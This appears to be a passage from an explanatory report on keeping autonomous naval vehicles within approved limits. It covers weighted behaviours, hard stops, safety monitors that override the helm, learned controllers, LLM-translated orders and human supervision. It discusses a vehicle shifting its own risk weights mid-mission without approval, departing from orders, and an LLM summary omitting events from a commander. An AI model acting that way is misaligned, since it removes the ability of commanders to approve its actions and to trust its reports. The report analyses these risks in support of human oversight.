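Here *f*₁(*a*) is the first behaviour's rating of the action and *w*₁ is the weight that people have given that behaviour.

Suppose a vehicle is searching eastward and a ship appears dead ahead. With invented ratings for three headings, the sums might be:

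| Heading | Search rating | Avoidance rating | Sum with equal weights | Sum with search weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 090° | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 110° | 70 | 60 | 130 | 270 |
| 150° | 10 | 100 | 110 | 130 |

With equal weights, the vehicle turns to 110°, which still covers some of the search area and begins to clear the ship. The method's main attraction is that it can find such compromises. But if the search has three times the weight, the vehicle carries straight on towards the ship. Other behaviours can override any limit that exists only as a weight.

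Gonzalez and colleagues saw autonomous boats leave their assigned area during tests on a river. Eight small boats had to reach simulated swimmers inside an area of 100 by 60 metres. Each boat ran separate behaviours for rescue, collision avoidance and staying in bounds. Two boats left the area in each of three runs with a hand-written rescue behaviour, and three or four left in each of three runs with a learned one. The researchers explain that the rescue behaviour could outweigh the boundary behaviour near the edge and produce wide turns. They suggest giving the boundary behaviour more weight, which should make departures rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

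### Boundaries that stop the vehicle

MOOS-IvP can also enforce limits that no weight can override. Benjamin, in *The OpRegionV24 Behavior*, describes a behaviour with three boundaries, normally one inside another:

- The core boundary marks the intended operating area. Crossing it triggers nothing, but it shows observers where the vehicle should be.
- Outside the save boundary, the behaviour rates headings by how directly they lead back. It also favours a moderate speed, by default 1 metre a second.
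- Outside the halt boundary, the vehicle makes an all-stop, and the helm no longer drives it.

On every cycle, the behaviour checks the mission time, depth, height above the seabed and halt boundary, in that order. Breaching any of these limits causes an all-stop. The stop doesn't enter the weighted sum, so a strong preference for searching can't outweigh it.

The settings need as much care as the mission orders. The behaviour checks a maximum time or depth only if the planner enters one. By default, the halt boundary becomes active only after the vehicle has been inside it for a second, so that the vehicle can travel there from its launch point. If the planner mistypes the boundary's coordinates and the vehicle never enters it, the boundary never becomes active. A time limit is a useful backup in that case, and it also reduces the area people have to search if an underwater vehicle disappears.

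Benjamin's example places the save boundary 5 metres outside the core and the halt boundary 10 metres outside it. A vehicle that crosses the save boundary at a right angle travels outward by at least its turning radius before it can start back, so the 5-metre gap between the boundaries suits only small, slow craft. A USV at 25 knots covers 5 metres in 0.4 seconds, less than the half-second it must spend outside the halt boundary before the software registers a breach.

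An all-stop can be dangerous too. A current of one knot carries a stopped vehicle about half a metre a second, possibly into a shipping lane. Other traffic may also hit it. In 2025, a drone boat struck a stalled one during US Navy tests off California. A submerged vehicle will float or sink, depending on its buoyancy. After a breach, an operator can reset the behaviour only if they can reach the vehicle.

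A research team with a chase boat can accept these risks more easily than a navy whose vehicle is hundreds of miles away. For a naval vehicle, crossing the save boundary should trigger the constraint branch in the orders while the vehicle can still manoeuvre, leaving the halt boundary as a last resort.

Some vehicles divide the work between two computers. *Engineering/tritoncam_hockey_stop.tl*, a mission file from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI), gives the vehicle's main computer an absolute range of depths. A second computer runs adaptive software that looks for targets and, when it detects one, requests the depth of the detection. If that depth is outside the permitted range, the system adjusts it to fall within the range. The adaptive software cannot change the range, and the vehicle later resumes its search within the same limits. This is safer than a weighted preference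 because a bad request cannot send the vehicle outside the permitted range, although it can still send it to the wrong depth within that range.

### How drift uses up a margin

All these boundaries depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which gets worse under water without satellite fixes. If the error again grows by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, it could reach 10 metres after 2 kilometres, or about 22 minutes at 3 knots. That would use up the whole margin in Benjamin's example.

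A planner can estimate the margin a boundary needs as

margin = *e* × *s* + *R* + *v* × *t*

where *e* is the drift as a fraction of distance, *s* is the distance since the last fix, *R* is the turning radius, *v* is the speed and *t* is the delay before the vehicle begins to turn. A vehicle that goes 40 kilometres between fixes, with a turning radius of 50 metres, a speed of 1.5 metres a second and a delay of one second, needs about 250 metres. In a square area with 2-kilometre sides, a margin that size along every edge removes 44 per cent of the usable space. The planner can recover some of it by having the vehicle surface more often for a fix, at a greater risk of detection or collision.

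Drift also makes violations hard to find afterwards. If the estimated position stays inside the boundary, the vehicle's log will show compliance even if the vehicle spent an hour in a marine preserve. The error may become apparent only when the vehicle surfaces and gets a fix. If the corrected position is outside the halt boundary, the vehicle may then stop in a prohibited area. A better design would shrink the permitted area as the position error grows and send the vehicle for a fix before that area becomes too small.

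### Closing at 40 knots

On the surface, the vehicle usually knows its position, but it may have little time to act. Suppose a USV travelling at 25 knots meets a ship coming towards it at 15. They close at 40 knots, or about 20.6 metres a second. If the USV detects the ship at 5,000 metres, it has

(5,000 − 1,000) / 20.6 ≈ 194 seconds

before the ship reaches its 1,000-metre limit. If it detects the ship at 2,500 metres, it has only 73 seconds. Halving the detection range removes nearly two-thirds of the time.

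The USV can't spend all that time deciding, because it has to turn before the ship reaches the limit. If the ship holds its course and the USV turns instantly, the smallest turn that keeps them *m* metres apart is

θ = arcsin(*m*/*d*) + arcsin((*V*/*v*) × (*m*/*d*))

where *d* is the distance when the USV turns, *V* is the ship's speed and *v* is the USV's.

| Detection range | Time until the limit | Turn if it acts at once | Turn if it acts after 60 seconds |
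|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 194 s | 18° | 25° |
| 2,500 m | 73 s | 37° | 81° |

The software could easily take that minute to confirm that a radar echo is not a wave, work out the ship's course and choose a response. The delay matters little at the longer range, but at the shorter range it turns an ordinary change of course into an emergency manoeuvre, and a real boat needs time and space to complete the turn.

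Even if the USV stops dead when it detects the ship at 2,500 metres, a ship that holds its course still reaches the limit 194 seconds later. Slowing to 10 knots gives the USV 117 seconds instead of 73, but it must then turn at least 60 degrees instead of 37 because it moves out of the way more slowly. A mission's speed limit should therefore depend on how far the vehicle can see, and should fall in fog or rough water only if the vehicle has also planned how to turn.

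### Why the collision regulations are hard to encode

The calculation gives the size of a turn, and the collision regulations cover its direction and which vessel should make it. When two powered vessels meet head-on, each turns to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. A programmer can encode that rule fairly easily if the software can recognize a head-on meeting.

Many of the other rules depend on judgement. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency (2025)* points out that the regulations were written for human crews, and that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition. A safe distance between two dinghies in a harbour would be reckless between two tankers. A programmer still has to choose a number or a formula, and so makes a decision that the regulations leave to the person on watch.

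The regulations also hold a vessel responsible for neglecting any precaution that the "ordinary practice of seamen" requires. This includes precautions that no list of manoeuvres would cover, such as giving extra room to a yacht whose crew seem inexperienced. The standard is what competent mariners do, so a programmer can't learn everything the rule requires from its text.

Keeping a proper lookout is similarly difficult, because the rule requires a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision as well as the detection of objects. A radar may detect two fishing boats and measure their speeds correctly but miss the net they are towing between them, which a sailor would notice.

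The rules for giving way mostly describe meetings between two vessels. If one ship is crossing from a USV's port side and another from its starboard side, the USV should normally hold its course and speed for the first and give way to the second, but it can't do both. The regulations allow a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but they leave the choice of action to seamanship.

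Mission orders can conflict with the rules for avoiding collisions. If another ship has to give way, the USV should at first hold its course so that the ship's crew can predict its movements. The crew may plan to pass at 600 metres, which is safe but would break the USV's order to stay at least 1,000 metres from other ships. Turning away early would obey the order but confuse the crew. A planner could avoid this by setting a shorter minimum distance for crossing ships or by keeping the USV out of busy waters.

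People also break the regulations. The 2025 review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of the regulations were the largest contributing factor. Software that reliably obeys the simple rules might prevent many ordinary accidents. The evidence that it would help is weaker for unusual encounters in which even a careful crew must improvise.

### What the new shipping code requires

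In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which took effect on 1 July. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships in non-commercial service, so it doesn't cover naval vehicles. It applies to cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Small craft such as the Corsair would fall below that threshold even in civilian use. The collision regulations, however, do apply to naval vessels.

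A navy could still borrow from the code, which requires an "operational envelope", a description of the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its own design limits. If the ship as a whole leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and can test, and that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment. This is close to the NPS method of constraints and a third branch, but the code also calls for evidence that the fallback is effective, and possibly for several independent fallbacks. The "mission abort" in the search-and-sample mission would not meet this standard.

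The code is less helpful for encoding the collision regulations because it doesn't define their vague terms numerically. It requires autonomous navigation systems to have a way to comply with the regulations in good time and without creating another intolerable risk.

In the draft international safety code for autonomous ships, the rules on human control would be the hardest for a navy to accept. Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene when necessary. Operators should always be able to take over, and the master must approve any change to the voyage plan before it takes effect. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that this required oversight seems to contradict the code's definition of an autonomous ship. The contradiction is milder if a ship can steer itself while a person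 remains ready to intervene, but much sharper for a naval vehicle that has to keep radio silence.

The code may later become binding. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets a target of adopting a mandatory version by July 2030 and bringing it into force in January 2032. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* records that several delegations found this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. A period of gathering experience with the voluntary code should come first, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how to organize it. One likely source is Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, whose second stage uses four vessels and two remote operations centres.

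### A safety monitor that can override the helm

Engineers can prevent most collisions without resolving every ambiguity in the collision regulations. They can let the helm choose its actions and add a simpler program, the monitor, that intervenes only when an action would be dangerous. The helm can then be complicated, or even untrustworthy in some respects, as long as the monitor is reliable.

*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind. The monitor receives the thrust and rudder commands that the ordinary controller chooses, and calculates which commands would keep the boat safe even if every nearby vessel did the worst thing it could, such as turning towards the boat at full speed. If the chosen commands are safe, the monitor passes them through unchanged. Otherwise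 it substitutes the nearest safe ones.

The mathematics uses a quantity *h* that is positive when the boat is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For two vessels a distance *d* apart, with a safety radius *r*,

*h* = *d*² − *r*²

The monitor allows *h* to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The constant α determines how late the monitor intervenes. For two vessels moving along the line between them, the rule becomes a limit on how fast they may close:

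closing speed ≤ α(*d*² − *r*²) / 2*d*

Paine and colleagues mostly used a radius of 15 metres and an α of 1 per second. The permitted closing speed is then 4.4 metres a second at 20 metres, 1.9 at 17 metres and zero at 15. The monitor treats the other boat as approaching at its top speed. If that is 2 metres a second, the monitored boat may approach at up to 2.4 metres a second when they are 20 metres apart, but must already be moving away at 17 metres.

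These settings wouldn't suit a fast naval craft. With a 1,000-metre radius and the same α, the monitor would first intervene in the 40-knot encounter about 21 metres before the limit, far too late for a real boat to turn. With an α of 0.05, it would intervene at a range of about 1,500 metres, which is about 500 metres before the limit.

The researchers ran 100,000 simulated encounters with each of three methods. In every trial, boats started around a 64-metre circle and crossed to the other side at the same time.

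| Method | Passes under 10 m | Collisions (under 3 m) | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-regulation behaviours | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Monitor | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The monitor prevented the collisions and the behaviours made the boats' routes much more efficient, which is good evidence for using both. But the boats travelled at only 1 to 2 metres a second, and the simulated wind and waves pushed them by no more than 0.02 metres a second. The absence of collisions supports a collision rate below about 3 in 100,000 in that calm simulated water, but it is weak evidence of how the boats would perform in a strait with a two-knot current.

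Paine and colleagues also tested the monitor on the water with three different USVs and a crewed boat, whose driver sometimes deliberately ignored the regulations. The vessels crossed the circle repeatedly for about an hour without colliding. This is encouraging because the software's designers had not scripted the driver's actions, though an hour is a short test.

The river trials by Gonzalez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, had less consistent results. Their monitor was supposed to keep boats 13 metres apart, but in the six runs with eight boats, vessels came within 4 metres of each other nine times. The researchers had added the monitor because river currents could push boats together, yet its simple model of motion doesn't include currents. The monitor may well have prevented collisions.

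The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the USV has data on where each neighbour is and how fast it can move and turn, and that the USV can manoeuvre at least as quickly. An undetected fishing boat breaks the first assumption, and a fast warship approaching a slow USV breaks the second. Sometimes no available command is safe, and the monitor then relaxes the limit as little as possible.

A monitor that overrides the vehicle's actions should report each override to the mission software. A vehicle that needs frequent overrides is probably in water too crowded for its task, even if it hasn't hit anything. The planner could set a maximum number of overrides in ten minutes as a constraint, so that a vehicle that exceeds it leaves the area under its approved orders.

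Designers also have to decide which limits the monitor will enforce. In the river trials, it enforced the distance between boats but not the boundary of the operating area. Keeping the boats inside that boundary depended on a weight. If an officer has approved a limit as absolute and the vehicle can measure it, the monitor or a hard stop should enforce it.

### Controllers that learn

A monitor matters more when nobody can understand the controller it supervises. In the river trials, each boat's learned rescue behaviour came from a small neural network with just over 200 adjustable numbers. An officer could read all of them and still not be able to work out what the boat would do.

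Gonzalez and colleagues produced these networks by a form of artificial evolution. A program tried teams of networks in simulated missions, kept the better ones, altered them slightly and tried again, using 30,000 missions for each team. To decide how much each boat had contributed, it compared the number of rescues with the number the team would have made without that boat:

boat's credit = team's rescues − rescues without that boat

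If two boats reach the same swimmer, neither earns credit, since the other would have made the rescue anyway. This favours teams that spread out.

On the river, teams of eight boats using learned control travelled 20 per cent less distance in total than teams using hand-written control, but in every trial they took longer to reach all 40 swimmers. The swimmers were simulated, and software gave each boat readings based on their true positions. The trials therefore tested steering and coordination, but not whether a boat could find a person in the water.

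In a separate simulation, the researchers trained a team without the collision-regulation behaviour and then restored it at different weights. With eight other boats in the way, the team could rescue more swimmers only by accepting more near misses. The researchers suggest that a cautious team running out of time might shift its weights during the mission, accepting a higher risk of collision to save more people.

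A vehicle that adjusts its own weights in an emergency may sometimes make the right choice, since a human captain might make the same one. But it trades the safety of one group of people for that of another without anyone's approval, and it changes what the orders mean after an officer has signed them. The commander could instead approve two sets of weights in advance, with a measurable condition for switching, such as a confirmed person in the water and no crewed vessel within 500 metres. The vehicle would still respond to the emergency, and a person would have decided how much risk it could impose on others.

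Learned controllers are also sensitive to errors in what they detect. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, address tracking software that misestimates its own error. During training, their method compares the tracker's estimated error with its actual error and relies less on observations where the two disagree. A safety monitor then checks the controller's actions. In simulation, the vehicle succeeded in 82 per cent of trials with ten other ships, more than in training. Coping at all with unfamiliar traffic is an achievement for a learned controller, but an 18 per cent failure rate is still far too high for a vehicle among merchant ships. The method also has not been tested with real radar or at sea.

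### Giving orders in ordinary language

Some researchers want operators to give vehicles tasks in plain sentences. In *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025), the operator of two underwater vehicles types a request such as "inspect the port side of the hull". A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, converts the request into structured tasks. A mission manager is meant to carry these out through a behaviour tree, a branching chart of steps that the operator can inspect and change. A person steers one vehicle by joystick, and the other has learned to stay in formation and keep the same part of the hull in view.

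The researchers call their results preliminary, and each part of the system had a different kind of test:

| Part | Test |
|---|---|
| Language model | Simulation only |
| Behaviour tree | Unfinished, so the researchers set up the mission steps by hand |
| One vehicle, called Zeno | A lake |
| Second vehicle, ship's hull and communications | Simulated, without currents or sensor noise |

None of the system was tested at sea. The researchers define useful measures, such as the number of near collisions and the share of time the target stays in view, but report no figures for them. They also say that the language interface reduces the operator's mental workload, but report no measurement of it. The study shows that the parts can work in favourable conditions, which is a reasonable first step for hull inspection but far from enough to show that the system could carry out a naval mission.

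For military use, the larger problem is ensuring that approved orders keep their meaning, as the NPS researchers require. If an officer approves an English sentence and a language model then translates it, the vehicle runs instructions the officer has never seen. An order to "keep well clear of the shipping lane" could become a limit of 200 metres or 2,000. Checking the orders' form or the digital signature on the original sentence would not reveal a wrong distance.

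Caissutti and colleagues note that language models invent things, lack a connection to live sensor data and behave unpredictably, so they use the model only to specify goals and summarize feedback. The model does not steer the vehicle, but if it misreads a goal, it can do as much harm as a bad turn would.

The solution is to have the model translate the mission from ordinary language into structured orders before the operator approves it. The operator could then check, rehearse and sign the draft as if a person had written it. The model would save typing and might point out a missing branch. If the same sentence produces different orders on repeated attempts, the operator has probably found an ambiguity to fix. Identical drafts are less informative, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

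This rules out changing a vehicle's goals through casual conversation during a mission, unless a person approves the new structured orders before they take effect. Reports from the vehicle need the same caution. If a summary omits even one abandoned search or close pass, a commander could approve the next mission based on a false account of the last one, so the operator needs to see the vehicle's original log alongside the summary.

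## Supervising at a distance and planning for lost contact

An operator can check a vehicle's summary against its log only once the log arrives. While the vehicle is away, its supervisor usually has much less information, perhaps a position, the current goal and a line about what has happened since the last report.

### What a supervisor can do

The supervisor watches the mission, answers requests for permission, and can change the orders or recall the vehicle. Watching mostly means comparing progress with the plan. If a search should take six hours and the vehicle reports success after two, the supervisor has good reason to doubt the report.

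Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish prior control from real-time control. Under prior control, people decide before the problem arises, when they have time to think but know less about the situation. Under real-time control, they decide as it happens, with better information but perhaps too little time. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and reserving real-time control for late adjustments.

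A UUV's reporting schedule limits real-time control. If the vehicle makes contact every six hours, a recall order takes an average of three hours to reach it, and six at worst.

Changing the orders is riskier than recalling the vehicle, because the supervisor has little time to rehearse the new version. A safer method is to approve several plans before launch and later send a message that selects one. The vehicle then follows only orders that an officer has checked and signed, and the message is short enough to send by acoustic modem.

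A request for permission should include the proposed action, a deadline and what the vehicle will do if nobody answers. Otherwise the supervisor can't tell how urgent the request is or what will happen without a reply. In 2013, Brutzman and colleagues listed the criteria for seeking outside permission among the constraints that still needed cataloguing.

### Choosing what happens when contact fails

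Lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle's orders tell it to do when contact with its supervisor fails. There are five basic choices.

| Choice | Safe when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The task is unarmed and the orders cover the likely events | The supervisor needed to stop the mission |
| Wait | The outage is short and there is little traffic | A current carries the vehicle into a shipping lane, or its battery runs down |
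| Surface and report | The water is open and no enemy is near | A ship is overhead, or an enemy detects the transmission |
| Return | The route home is clear | The vehicle crosses traffic unsupervised or leads an enemy to its base |
| Shut down | Any movement would be more dangerous than stopping | The vehicle becomes a drifting hazard, or an enemy recovers it |

For a USV, the equivalent of surfacing is trying another radio or moving to where reception is better.

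One lost-link behaviour rarely suits a whole mission. Stopping may be right beside a pier but dangerous in a strait, so the writer should set the behaviour separately for each goal. The writer can also combine behaviours in sequence, so that a USV might try its other radios, wait for 20 minutes, move to an agreed meeting point and go home only if nobody contacts it there.

The writer also has to decide how long an interruption must last before it counts as a lost link. Suppose a satellite link drops out 20 times a day for an average of two minutes, and the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones rare. The expected number each day that last longer than *T* minutes is

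20 × e^(−*T*/2)

A two-minute threshold would trigger the lost-link behaviour about seven times a day. A ten-minute threshold would reduce that to about once a week, but a USV at 25 knots would travel more than 4 nautical miles before reacting.

An enemy who knows how the vehicles respond to lost contact can exploit it. If every vehicle returns, the enemy can clear an area by jamming, without firing a shot. If every vehicle continues, the enemy can cut off the supervisor just before presenting a decoy. The second danger is worse for an armed vehicle, so any permission to fire should lapse when contact is lost.

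A submerged UUV is normally silent, so the supervisor recognises a lost link by a missed report. The supervisor then has to consider whether the vehicle has sunk, has a broken radio or is staying down to avoid a ship. If the vehicle follows a fixed procedure when it loses contact, the supervisor can estimate where it should be, warn other vessels and decide where to search.

### Following a submarine into a marine preserve

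The case of the submarine that escapes into a marine preserve shows how much depends on the reporting schedule. Brutzman and colleagues propose that the trailing UUV either abort or flag the decision. It could also continue, an option they do not offer.

Suppose the UUV reports every six hours, both vessels travel at 5 knots, and the preserve is a square 20 nautical miles across. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

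Aborting keeps the UUV out of the preserve but loses the submarine. After three hours, the submarine could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After six hours, the area is four times as large. If the base is 300 nautical miles away, the UUV also takes two and a half days to get home and does no more useful work on that patrol.

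The UUV could stay on patrol and try to go around the preserve. If the submarine crosses straight from the middle of one side to the middle of the other, it covers 20 nautical miles in four hours. The UUV has to cover 40 nautical miles around the edge, which takes eight hours. By then the submarine may be 20 nautical miles beyond the far side.

The delay from flagging a problem depends on when the UUV sends the message. If it waits for its next scheduled report, the commander learns of the problem three hours later on average. If the UUV dives again before the commander answers, it has to wait another six hours for the reply. If it holds at the boundary all that time, it will lose the submarine, just as it would by aborting, though it saves the trip home. If it follows the submarine in the meantime, it enters the preserve without permission.

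The UUV could instead break its schedule and report at once. If the answer took 20 minutes, the submarine would have moved less than 2 nautical miles and might still be within sonar range. Transmitting might reveal the UUV's position, but a submarine that has entered a preserve to escape already suspects it is being followed, so the UUV has less secrecy to lose than usual.

People ashore can also investigate questions that the UUV cannot, such as whether the prohibition applies to naval vehicles. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea exempts warships and other government ships in non-commercial service from its environmental rules, but requires states to ensure that these ships comply as far as is reasonable and practicable. A coastal state's own law, or the navy's orders, may be stricter.

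If it continues, the UUV can keep tracking the submarine. But the crossing takes four hours and reports are six hours apart, so there is a one-in-three chance that the UUV will enter and leave the preserve before its commander knows. A quiet, unarmed vehicle may do little physical harm there. A general rule that lets it follow a target across boundaries is more dangerous, because the next boundary could be another country's territorial sea.

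For an unarmed UUV on this schedule, it is best for the commander to decide before launch. The orders could permit it to follow a submarine into this preserve for up to four hours, without using active sonar or approaching the seabed, and require a report when it leaves. A commander unwilling to sign those orders should choose abort and accept that the submarine may get away. Flagging is useful mainly when the UUV can report immediately and wait for an answer.

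Brutzman and colleagues call their design "semi-autonomous" because it refers difficult cases to people. They say it ensures that either the vehicle avoids inadvertent violations or responsible people have approved the action. This claim is too strong, because the UUV has to recognize that it has reached the boundary, which is difficult if its position estimate has drifted, and people have to answer in time to make a difference.

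### How many vehicles one person can supervise

A supervisor with good communications may still have too little time. Suppose one person supervises 12 vehicles, each vehicle asks for permission twice an hour and each answer takes four minutes. The work required is

12 × 2 × 4 = 96 minutes of attention per hour

The supervisor can answer 15 of the 24 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by nine an hour. After a four-hour watch, 36 requests are unanswered.

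Seven vehicles need 56 minutes of attention an hour, which seems just manageable. But requests don't arrive at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random, with a fraction ρ of the supervisor's time taken up by answers of *s* minutes each, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is

ρ*s* / 2(1 − ρ)

| Vehicles | Attention needed per hour | Average wait before an answer begins |
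|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 5 | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 48 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 7 | 56 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 12 | 96 minutes | Grows without limit |

On these assumptions, five vehicles is a sensible maximum, since the supervisor also needs time to watch them. Even five may be too many if they work close together, because a single fishing fleet could cause them all to send requests at once, and the fifth would then wait 16 minutes.

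Some decisions can't wait for a supervisor's answer, even when the supervisor is free. In the earlier example of a USV and a ship closing at 40 knots, the USV had 194 seconds before the ship reached the USV's 1,000-metre limit. An answer that took four minutes would come too late, so the vehicle has to avoid collisions by itself.

Navies have a practical reason to give each operator more vehicles. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* points out that every operator aboard a ship needs a bunk and food, and adds to the demand for other staff. It describes a demonstration, organized by the US military's Joint Staff, in which one operator directed three USVs to swarm a target. The operator was either in the loop or on it. An operator in the loop has to approve every action, which takes much more attention than watching from on the loop, at least until something goes wrong. The demonstration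 shows that one person can direct three boats in a planned attack. But the account doesn't include how often the operator intervened, so we can't tell from it how many boats one person could supervise through a night among merchant ships.

*Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* (Holloway, 2025) describes trials over a greater distance, in which the US 6th Fleet in Italy controlled several USVs in Portugal. In the copy carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service, programme manager Michael Grass says that the control software reduces operator workload. It may, but he speaks for the programme responsible for the software. A useful trial would record how many requests each vehicle made, how long operators took to answer and how many mistakes they missed.

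The idea of one person controlling several systems from one screen is not new. Naval News' *US Navy Highlights TF 59 Contributions to Fleet’s Unmanned Vision* calls it the "single pane of glass" of Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that worked with unmanned systems. Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* reports that the US Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and special operations forces have all sought similar controllers. With a common screen, the operator doesn't have to learn several systems or switch between them, but still needs as much time to consider whether a vehicle should enter a prohibited area.

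A navy can reduce the load by adding supervisors, but two people sharing the 12 vehicles would each still be busy for 48 minutes an hour. Better orders may help more. If a planner finds that half the requests concern the same harmless situation, the commander can include instructions for it in the orders, which halves the work without rushing the supervisors.

### Overtrust and loss of awareness

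Cutting the time spent on each answer from four minutes to two would also halve the load, and a tired supervisor can do this by approving requests without examining them. The navy's records would still list a human approval for every action.

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of these after the first half-hour. In experiments that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993, people monitored an automatic system while doing other tasks. They caught fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Someone who supervises several vehicles is especially likely to miss an error, because the vehicles are dependable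 and each one takes attention from the others.

People have already died in air defence because operators trusted an automated system too much. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile. The US Defense Science Board later found that operators' training had encouraged them to trust the system's software.

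Overtrust is hard to detect from ordinary results. Suppose a supervisor with five vehicles receives 80 requests in an eight-hour shift and should refuse one. Someone who approves everything will be right almost 99 per cent of the time. The navy could insert realistic test requests that deserve refusal and measure how many the supervisor catches. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. The system would have to block any approval of a test request before it reached a real vehicle.

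Van Diggelen and colleagues expect people to get better at predicting a system's responses as they gain experience with it. This is a good reason to keep supervisors with the same vehicles, but experience with a vehicle in calm water may lead them to trust it too much in rough water. Supervisors need practice with failures, including some that the vehicle reports as successes.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also warn against asking people to make decisions without enough time or information. If an autonomous car suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic, the driver becomes a scapegoat for a fault in the design. A navy does the same if it assigns 12 vehicles to one supervisor and then blames that person for approving a bad request. The supervisor may have been careless, but whoever set the workload could have calculated how little time it left for each request.

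### Should a vehicle ever depart from its orders?

With crewed ships, navies deal with lost contact partly through mission command. A commander explains what subordinates should achieve and why, then lets them choose how. If the orders no longer fit the situation, navies expect captains to use their initiative to serve the commander's purpose. At Copenhagen in 1801, Horatio Nelson kept fighting after his superior signalled him to break off, and won. Historians disagree about whether the signal was meant to leave him a choice, but in either case he had more than the signal to guide him, because he knew his superior, could see the battle and understood what the fleet had come to do.

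Sailors must also refuse manifestly unlawful orders. In 1918 a German submarine sank the hospital ship Llandovery Castle and fired on its lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921. The court rejected their defence that they had obeyed their commander, because anyone would have recognized the order as unlawful.

A vehicle following the NPS method can refuse an order only if the order conflicts with a constraint people have given it. It could reject an order to attack a ship that matches its list of hospital ships. It would not reject the order if nobody had listed the ship, or if the target were lifeboats described as "small surface contacts". The duty to refuse covers orders so obviously wrong that nobody should need a rule against them, and people can easily leave these out of a list because they seem too obvious to include.

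Using unmanned vehicles therefore removes a safeguard. An unlawful order to a crewed ship has to pass through several people, any of whom may object, whereas an order to 20 vehicles may need only one signature. A navy could restore some of the protection by requiring a second officer to approve any order to use force, and by having a separate authority install constraints that the commander cannot remove. The people who prepare and supervise the vehicles still have a duty to refuse unlawful orders.

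The best argument for giving a vehicle wider discretion is that obeying orders literally can do harm. Suppose a USV's orders are to hold position at the edge of a swept channel, and it detects a ferry heading into the mines. Moving to warn the ferry would break the order, but any sensible captain would do it. Planners can add this case to the orders, but they will miss others, and a vehicle that can reason from the purpose of its mission might handle some of them. A 2019 article from the U.S. Naval Institute held that humans are good at sensing context and machines are not. Software has improved greatly since then, so this objection is now weaker.

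The case for narrower discretion holds even if the machines are intelligent. An officer can take responsibility for orders whose consequences they understand, but less easily for whatever a vehicle infers from a statement of purpose. Errors may also spread further, since a flaw in shared software could affect every vehicle in a fleet on the same day, while one captain's poor judgement affects one ship. An enemy who discovers that vehicles will leave their posts to help a ferry can also lure them away by imitating one.

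One compromise is to let a vehicle depart from its orders only to act more cautiously. It could keep further away, break off or ask for help on its own initiative, but never use more force, enter another area or stay longer than its orders allow. This is a good default for most unarmed work, but it fails when leaving is more dangerous than staying, as it would be for a USV marking the edge of a minefield.

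Van Diggelen and colleagues would also not regard caution as morally neutral, because they count deciding not to act as a moral decision. They want humans to make all such decisions, though machines may carry them out. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. A USV ordered to neutralize whatever it classifies as a threat has some freedom to interpret the order. A mine that explodes when it recognizes a particular ship's sound falls between the two. The researchers find no clear boundary along this range and leave the distinction to expert judgement.

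On that view, a vehicle may break off a mission under a condition that people chose beforehand, but not because of its own assessment of the mission. This is too strict for an unarmed vehicle that meets something nobody foresaw, since stopping to request instructions is usually better than continuing. The view is much more convincing when applied to the use of force. Wider discretion should depend on trials of the particular task, including attempts to deceive the vehicle, and an officer should approve the limits of that discretion before each mission.

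### Seahawk and the loss of the controlling ship

The US Navy is working through these questions during a deployment. Acting navy secretary Hung Cao announced that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group had deployed on 8 October with a medium USV, according to *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026). The navy would not identify the vessel, but an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* said it was Seahawk. The maker, Leidos, had already named Seahawk as part of the group.

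Cao invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". The Maritime Executive reports that Seahawk carried no weapons when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and that the navy has not released details of its current equipment.

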